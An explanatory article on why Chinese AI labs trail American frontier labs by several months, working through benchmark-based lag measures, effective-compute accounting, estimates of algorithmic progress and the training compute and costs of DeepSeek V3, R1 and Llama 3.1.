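# Chips or know-how: how to tell why Chinese AI labs lag the frontier

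## What is the lag, and what are the two explanations?

Since 2023, American companies have built every frontier AI model, meaning the most capable models of the day, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Chinese companies have reached the same levels of capability some months later. The American companies, or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The leader is whoever reaches a level of capability first, the follower is whoever reaches it later, and the lag is the time between the two. On broad measures, the Chinese lag in 2026 has mostly been between four and eight months.

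The lag has two main explanations. Chinese labs may have too few chips, since US export controls restrict which ones they can buy. Or they may lack engineering knowledge that American labs keep to themselves. Both could contribute, in any proportion.

### Compute, know-how and the finished model

A lab trains a model by running calculations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). These calculations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and a run is the training of one model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

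Know-how is whatever raises a lab's compute efficiency, which is the capability it gets from each unit of training compute. Some of it is written down in papers, code and internal documents, and can be shared quickly. The rest is tacit, such as an engineer's sense of which small experiments' results will still hold at a hundred times the scale, or whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover. Other labs acquire tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it or by making the same mistakes themselves.

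You can't tell from the scores of released models alone whether an AI lab lags because it has less compute or because it uses its compute less efficiently, since either can lead to the same score on the same day. Similarly, suppose two bakeries open at the same hour, and by noon one has made 200 good loaves and the other 100. The second may have half as many ovens, or just as many ovens and a baker who ruins half the batches, or three quarters as many ovens and a baker who ruins a third of the batches. A customer who sees only the shelves can't tell which.

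Distillation makes it harder to separate the two explanations. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and, more loosely, using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. A lagging lab that distils a leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's chips and know-how without having either.

Commentators disagreed about how much skill, chips and copying each contributed to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, and the model's scores fit any of their explanations. Days before the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Then Moonshot, a start-up of roughly 300 people, came close to the best American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* collected the reactions. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind,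 thought that a small lab with good taste in research can reduce the compute that a frontier model needs. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, also credited the team's research, but he pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad, so Moonshot may have been less short of chips than people assumed. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind did not believe that distillation alone could explain the results. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi considered distillation from Anthropic's Claude models a partial explanation, and nowhere near a complete one.

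### Putting models on one scale

Explaining the lag starts with measuring it, which is difficult. Evaluators test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A gap in benchmark scores has to be converted into time to give a lag. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3% on benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. On LiveBench, the benchmark behind the comparison, DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. That 2.3-point gap could mean a lag of three weeks or ten months, depending on when American models first passed 81.1. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the test became too easy.

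A lag in months therefore needs a single capability score for each model, valid across many tests, and a dated record of the leader's scores. The usual route to the first is item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing. When students sit different exams, their raw marks do not compare. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory:

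p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, θ − δ = 0 and the model succeeds half the time. One unit more capability raises that to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. To fit the formula, a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the evaluators' results.

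Only the difference θ − δ enters the formula, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. CAISI chose a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI weighted five fields equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) so that a field with many benchmarks would not dominate.

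Epoch's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it differs by giving each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. A model can be scored without being tested on every benchmark, because the benchmarks it was tested on have known positions on the common scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

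Both methods assume that one number can represent a model's general ability, an assumption that fits K3 poorly. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 took first place in a front-end programming ranking in which people vote for the result they prefer, but solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%. A single estimate of the lag averages K3's lead in front-end programming with its large deficit in mathematics.

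### Looking back and looking forward

Even when people agree on scores and dates, "how far behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. As scaling01 notes, people usually mean the first, since it needs only past data, while the second is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and much else.

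The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. If the leader is g points ahead and gains a points a year, while the follower gains b points a year, the backward-looking lag is g/a years and the forward-looking lag is g/b years. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. In its data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, and K3 was the best Chinese model at 157.3. At the frontier's pace, that gap is a backward-looking lag of a little over four months. If Chinese models gained only 10 points a year, the forward-looking lag would be about six months.

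When K3 came out, scaling01 estimated both lags. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. The trend of Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, while Moonshot's own steeper trend would reach it in about 8.6 months. These forecasts use a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. Epoch's later score is almost two points higher, which would presumably make the dates earlier.

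K3's lag is given as a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months because labs release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two successive frontier models. K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Its lag is 5.3 months counted from the first and 4.4 months counted from the second. Another method is to draw smooth lines through both countries' records and measure the time between them, which gave 6.1 months for K3.

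### The main estimates

The most widely used long-run estimate comes from Epoch AI, which puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and measures how long it has been since the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. That analysis ends in December 2025. Applying the same rule to Epoch's September 2026 scores gives the following lags for four of this year's Chinese models. Epoch did not publish these lags itself.

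| Model | Release | ECI | First US record more than one point higher | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

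The lag is less precise than its decimals imply. GPT-5 Pro scored 1.05 points above V4 Pro. If the gap had been 0.95, the rule would have treated the two as equal and the lag would have been 5.2 months. The scores are uncertain by much more than a tenth of a point. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on Epoch's trend line for the frontier puts K3 about three to seven months behind.

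CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is longer. Its May 2026 evaluation put the model about eight months behind the frontier and level with GPT-5. Epoch also scores V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, so the two bodies agree on how good the model is but measure the lag differently. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. Epoch counts the lag only from October, when an American model first moved more than a point ahead. DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only about two months, because V4 Pro looks roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks the company reported.

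Claims about K3 vary even more. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on its own index, placed K3 third in the world and judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. scaling01 measured a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, but pointed out that 58% of the weighting comes from short programming jobs and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. But in cyber security, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models in preliminary tests, which included writing working exploits for software flaws.

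So the choice of tests accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but the date of measurement matters too. The lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model is released, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. On 1 September K3 was still the strongest Chinese model in Epoch's data, and by Epoch's rule its lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that K3 had also slipped from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking by mid-September. An average over many months, like Epoch's seven-month figure, includes the waits between releases that headlines about a new model leave out.

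Some figures cited as the Chinese lag compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This overlaps with comparing Chinese and American models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed, but it is not the same comparison. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in that comparison is eight ECI points, which Epoch likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so converting points into months by eye is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also compares open models with closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article about cyber capabilities, gives the institute's estimate as four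 to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The models behind the newer figure include GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

All of these estimates are also based on release dates, and a lab may have a model for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. scaling01 suspects that American labs test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese labs, and that this could add another month to the true lag. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because for most American and Chinese models there is no public record of when employees could first use them.

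The broad indices are the better guide for explaining the lag, because a shortage of chips or know-how should show up across many kinds of task. On these indices, the Chinese lag in 2026 is roughly five to eight months, and K3's was about five months or slightly less at release.

The cause of the lag matters because chip export controls restrict a follower's compute, while secrecy and limits on distillation restrict its know-how. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington said they wanted stricter chip controls and anti-distillation measures to lengthen the American lead. How much either would lengthen it depends on whether the lag comes from a shortage of compute or of know-how.

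## How can a lag be divided between compute and know-how?

To divide a lag between compute and know-how, an analyst has to turn months into a ratio of compute. The usual tool is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency:

E = C × A

C is the training compute behind a lab's best model, in FLOP. A is the lab's efficiency relative to a reference lab and date that the analyst chooses. A lab with A = 2 can use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that the reference lab would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, better algorithms or data in effect give a lab a larger compute budget. Two labs with the same E therefore have equally capable models.

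Now suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by g every year and the follower is L years behind, in the backward-looking sense. The follower's E today equals the leader's E of L years ago. The leader's E has since multiplied by g^L, so that is the ratio between the two labs today:

g^L = (C_leader / C_follower) × (A_leader / A_follower)

The lag, the growth rate and the compute ratio together determine the efficiency ratio. The growth rate is the product of growth in training compute and growth in efficiency. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) further splits growth in training compute into growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar.

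Taking logarithms and dividing by ln g splits the lag itself:

L = ln(C_leader / C_follower) / ln g + ln(A_leader / A_follower) / ln g

The first term is the part of the lag due to compute, and the second is the part due to efficiency. The second term is negative if the follower is more efficient than the leader.

Both ratios have to compare the labs on the same date, because everyone's methods improve with time. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a lab that matches a seven-month-old model should need 2.8 times less compute than the original just to keep pace. Comparing a new Chinese model with the older American model it matches, and crediting the Chinese lab with all the compute it saved, would therefore overstate the lab's know-how.

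### A worked example

This example uses Epoch's long-run average lag of seven months and assumes that the leader has ten times the follower's compute and that leading training runs grow fivefold a year. The tenfold gap is a round number from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of GLM) combined. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Neither comparison measures C for the whole of Chinese and American AI, and the first includes compute used for purposes other than training.

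If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the leader's effective compute grows by 5 × 6 = 30 times a year, or 30^(7/12) = 7.3 times over seven months. The follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but lags by only seven months, so it must be 10 / 7.3 = 1.4 times more efficient than the leader. The compute gap alone would have put the follower 8.1 months behind, and its better efficiency shortens the lag by 1.1 months.

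The result changes with the assumed growth in efficiency:

| Efficiency growth per year | Growth of effective compute (g) | Gap in effective compute | Follower's efficiency | Months of lag from compute | Months of lag from know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 4.9× | 2.1× higher | 10.2 | −3.2 |
| 6× | 30× | 7.3× | 1.4× higher | 8.1 | −1.1 |
| 10× | 50× | 9.8× | about equal | 7.1 | −0.1 |
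| 16× | 80× | 12.9× | 1.3× lower | 6.3 | +0.7 |
| 60× | 300× | 27.9× | 2.8× lower | 4.8 | +2.2 |

If progress is fast, the leader gains more in seven months than a tenfold compute gap can explain, and the rest has to be know-how. If progress is slow, a seven-month lag is smaller than we would expect from the compute gap, and the follower appears to have better know-how than the leader. The two labs have equal know-how if efficiency grows about 10.4-fold a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of that rate.

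The result also depends on the compute gap and the lag. With efficiency growing sixfold, a tenfold compute gap and a seven-month lag, the follower comes out 1.4 times more efficient than the leader. If the compute gap is fivefold, it comes out 1.5 times less efficient. If the gap is still tenfold but the lag is eight months, the two are about equally efficient. But estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by far more than a factor of two, so the rate deserves the closest look.

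### Where the growth rates come from

The 3× figure is the oldest. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two bodies of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They fitted a formula for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, in which efficiency also improves steadily over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year.

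That finding rests on data that stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, the later stage in which labs teach models to follow instructions and reason through problems, and the data leave it out. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data also widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. Still, other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3× based on the falling price of using models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression to estimate that the progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or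 between 3× and 4× a year.

The 6× figure comes from the capability scale behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is what a lab gains by using more compute with its methods unchanged, and b is the quality of the methods. Measuring k required models of different sizes built to the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Fixing k at that average gave a value of b for every other model, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

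Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for the value of k, and the resulting rate is very sensitive to it. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and 20×. (A smaller k means that extra compute improves a model less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement.) Across the families, the plausible range runs from 1× to 50×. In the same paper's cross-checks, estimating k from all models with known compute gave 2.7×, a simple regression gave 20×, and directly comparing models of similar capability gave 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

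The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute required fell. It fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

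The individual lines vary widely, from a fall of only 2× a year to one of about 30,000×. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less, too soon for new discoveries to explain the difference. A critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. The researcher then left both out and still got 44× for the weighted average and 16× for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also thought later models might look better because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, which would inflate the rate.

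### Which rate belongs in the formula

The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's researcher wanted to know how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. They can distil the first model, use it to generate training data, or just be encouraged by knowing that the capability is possible. In the formula, g is the growth of the leader's effective compute, and the leader has no stronger model to learn from, so 16× to 60× is probably too high for g. That range could still be about right if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, because a better algorithm would then be equivalent to a very large increase in compute. The researcher raised that possibility but left it open.

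The 3× figure is probably too low, because it leaves out post-training. That leaves the middle of the table, where the follower's efficiency goes from slightly higher than the leader's to slightly lower. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and guesses a rate of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. In the worked example, 10× makes the leader and follower equally efficient. At 2× the follower is 2.6 times as efficient as the leader, and at 50× the leader is 2.5 times as efficient as the follower.

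Epoch AI points out that even the 10× guess is odd. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs are not different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of it, and that some improvements help more as training runs get bigger.

Growth in training compute is also uncertain. The fivefold figure roughly fits the *Rosetta Stone* data, where the frontier gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Better methods explain about 0.30 of that, leaving 0.25 for compute. At k = 0.168, a gain of 0.25 requires 4.5 times as much compute each year. But the growth has not been steady. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well. If the compute used in leading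 runs had only doubled each year, the follower in the worked example would be 1.3 times more efficient, even with efficiency growing 16× a year.

On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, ten times more compute adds k × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability, for any lab. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so it takes about 8.4 months to gain 0.39. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same know-how should therefore be 8.4 months behind, regardless of how much of the leader's progress comes from chips and how much from ideas. If Chinese labs have a tenth of the compute and are seven months behind, they would be slightly more efficient than American ones.

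The expected lag depends heavily on k. It drops to 6 months with the k of the Llama 3.1 models and rises to 10 months with that of the Llama 2 models. It also depends on the frontier's pace. Ho and colleagues found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, to 0.69 units a year, and at that speed a tenfold compute gap corresponds to a lag of 6.7 months.

If the compute gap really is tenfold, it is enough by itself to produce a lag of about the observed size. Chinese labs could still have a modest shortage of know-how, and a smaller compute gap would leave room for a larger one.

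### The same problem in economics

Economists have done this kind of accounting since the 1950s. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Robert Solow treated an economy's output as the result of its capital, its labour and a multiplier, also written A, for how productively it uses them. Nobody can observe A directly, so Solow worked out how much growth the extra capital and labour would explain and attributed the rest, now known as the Solow residual, to technical change. Output per hour of work in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed seven-eighths of the increase to A. Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large residual a year earlier and called it a "measure of our ignorance", since it contains everything the economist has failed to measure.

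In 1999, Robert Hall and Charles Jones applied the method to differences between countries in the same year, which is closer to comparing two labs. They found that capital and schooling explained only part of the difference in output per worker between rich and poor countries, and that most of the rest was residual. A follower lab's A is also a residual. It is whatever separates the follower from the leader after accounting for measured compute, and calling it know-how is an interpretation.

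Economists can also infer the relative importance of capital and labour from the shares of national income that go to profits and wages. The corresponding quantity for AI is k, but it can't be inferred from market data.

Two of the problems with Solow's method also apply to AI labs. The first is that errors in measuring inputs end up in the residual. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that most of the American residual disappeared if capital and labour were measured properly. Their critics thought they had overcorrected, but economists accepted the principle. Compute figures for AI labs are outside estimates based on things like model size and chip purchases. If a Chinese lab rents chips abroad and the estimates miss them, the formula will overstate the lab's know-how.

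Distillation causes the same error, because analysts usually count only the compute that trained the new model and not the compute that trained the model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirty times, but almost none of it would have been possible without the teacher. Spending on data can cause the opposite error. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and the resulting improvement shows up in their A, even though some of it comes from the size of their budgets and not from skill in choosing and preparing data.

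The second problem is that inputs and efficiency affect each other. A country with better technology attracts more investment, so a simple accounting credits capital with growth that technology caused. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes the equivalent point about Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Labs decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. A lab with excellent algorithms might scale up more, because its runs yield more, or less, because it is already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

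Whitfill also found a sign that the bias could be large. In controlled experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, more data reduces error about nine times as strongly as it does in the 2024 estimate. If the bias explained the whole gap, the estimate would overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine, but Whitfill warns that the results could differ for many other reasons.

The interaction between compute and know-how can also come from the technology itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design by training both at a range of small sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in logarithms,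 according to the paper's ICML 2026 version. That figure is uncertain because it is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP to models a hundred thousand times larger.

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, A is not a single number. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020's algorithms would need to match 2024's or the compute that 2024's algorithms would save in matching 2020's. The first would be larger, because that comparison is made at the larger scale. Two labs running identical code would likewise have different values of A if one had ten times the chips. Part of the follower's apparent know-how gap would therefore close as soon as it ran the same code on more chips.

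## How much compute does each side use?

The worked example gave the leader ten times the follower's compute. To replace that round number with a measured one, an analyst has to estimate the training compute of particular models. There are two ways to do this. The first works out how much arithmetic a model of a given size requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, each about three-quarters of an English word. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

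The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second its manufacturer says it can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

### One run, counted both ways

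DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3, its main model of December 2024, for outsiders to use both methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only some of them for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the active number as 37 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

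The second method uses the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China after US export controls blocked sales of its H100 there. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips' utilisation was about 33%.

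The 33% came from dividing one method's answer by the other's, so it doesn't check either method against the other. But DeepSeek also measured its utilisation directly. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip performed 385 trillion operations a second during V3's training, which is 39% of the peak. Each training step took about 20 seconds, and the chips were idle for about two of those seconds while waiting for their turn in the sequence of calculations.

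The difference between 33% and 39% has two causes. First, the 2.788 million chip-hours include about 120,000 for stages after pre-training. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed 273 billion tokens a day, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. Counting only those hours raises the utilisation to 35%. Second, the rule of 6 leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, because those comparisons use no parameters of their own. The rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3, while DeepSeek counts about 250 billion. Using DeepSeek's count raises the utilisation from 35% to 39%, so the two methods agree.

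The total can also depend on the counting rule. V3's training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of 6 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ by DeepSeek's count. Some engineers count attention as if every token were compared with all the others, including later ones, which would give 4.1 × 10²⁴. The highest figure is about 25% above the lowest, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in the lag.

The utilisation figure also depends on the number format. The 989 trillion figure is for BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, which uses 8 bits, and the H800 can perform twice as many FP8 operations a second. Against the FP8 peak, V3's utilisation is about 17% instead of 33%, although the chips did the same work. Neither peak is quite right for a run that mixed the two formats, but a compute estimate has to multiply the peak by the utilisation calculated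 from that same peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 33% would double the estimate of V3's compute.

High utilisation is partly a result of know-how. If a lab's engineers raise it from 30% to 40%, the same chips do a third more arithmetic. An analyst who measures compute in FLOP will count that improvement as more compute, while one who measures it in chip-hours will count it as better know-how. C in the formula is in FLOP, so the resulting A doesn't include a lab's skill at keeping its chips busy.

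### What the $5.6 million and the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers the official run that produced the released model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that DeepSeek stated the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design and retrain the model to measure the effect. Since the figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rent, it also excludes salaries and data.

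The figure for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is even easier to misread. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) totals 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Of these, 101,000 hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error without first studying worked examples. Another 5,000 went into creating training data, and 41,000 into R1 itself.

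But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 Base, the model produced by V3's pre-training, according to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The $294,000 therefore paid only for the last stage. Including V3's training run, the cost is about $5.9 million, or 20 times as much. DeepSeek also tested its approach on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and gave no cost for those experiments.

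The same correction applies to R1's compute, which includes V3's. Even at peak speed, R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would add only 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to V3's 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴. The total fits Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Treating the $294,000 as R1's whole cost would underestimate its compute by a factor of 20 and overestimate its efficiency by the same factor.

These costs are tiny next to outside estimates of what DeepSeek's hardware cost. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek has access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and has ordered many more H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia also made for China. It estimates that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them costs another $944 million. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a commentary on the same research, gives $1.3 billion for the servers and about 50,000 chips in total from the H100's generation, so the outside figures are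 rough.

The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures are compatible because the first is less than two months' rent on 2,048 chips, and the second is the purchase price of a much larger number that will last for years. Dividing the server cost by 50,000 chips suggests that buying the machines for V3's run would have cost $50–65 million. SemiAnalysis also notes that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and that the two use them for trading, serving customers, research and training. If the 20,000 H800s and H100s ran all year, V3's training would take up 1.6% of their time. DeepSeek could have run many experiments in the remaining time, but nobody outside the company knows how many it ran.

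First-hand evidence also suggests that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3's cluster could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over 2,000. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 10,000 H800s, most of them must have been elsewhere, and chips spread across several places are less useful for a single large run than the same number on one network.

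### American runs

The best American comparison with similar disclosures is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, notes that it took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, to train on a similar amount of text. All of its 405 billion parameters are active for every token, so the rule of 6 also gives about 11 times V3's compute, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. Meta used H100s, so the same rule implies 33% utilisation, equal to V3's. The H800's slower connections therefore don't seem to have reduced V3's utilisation much, presumably because DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around them.

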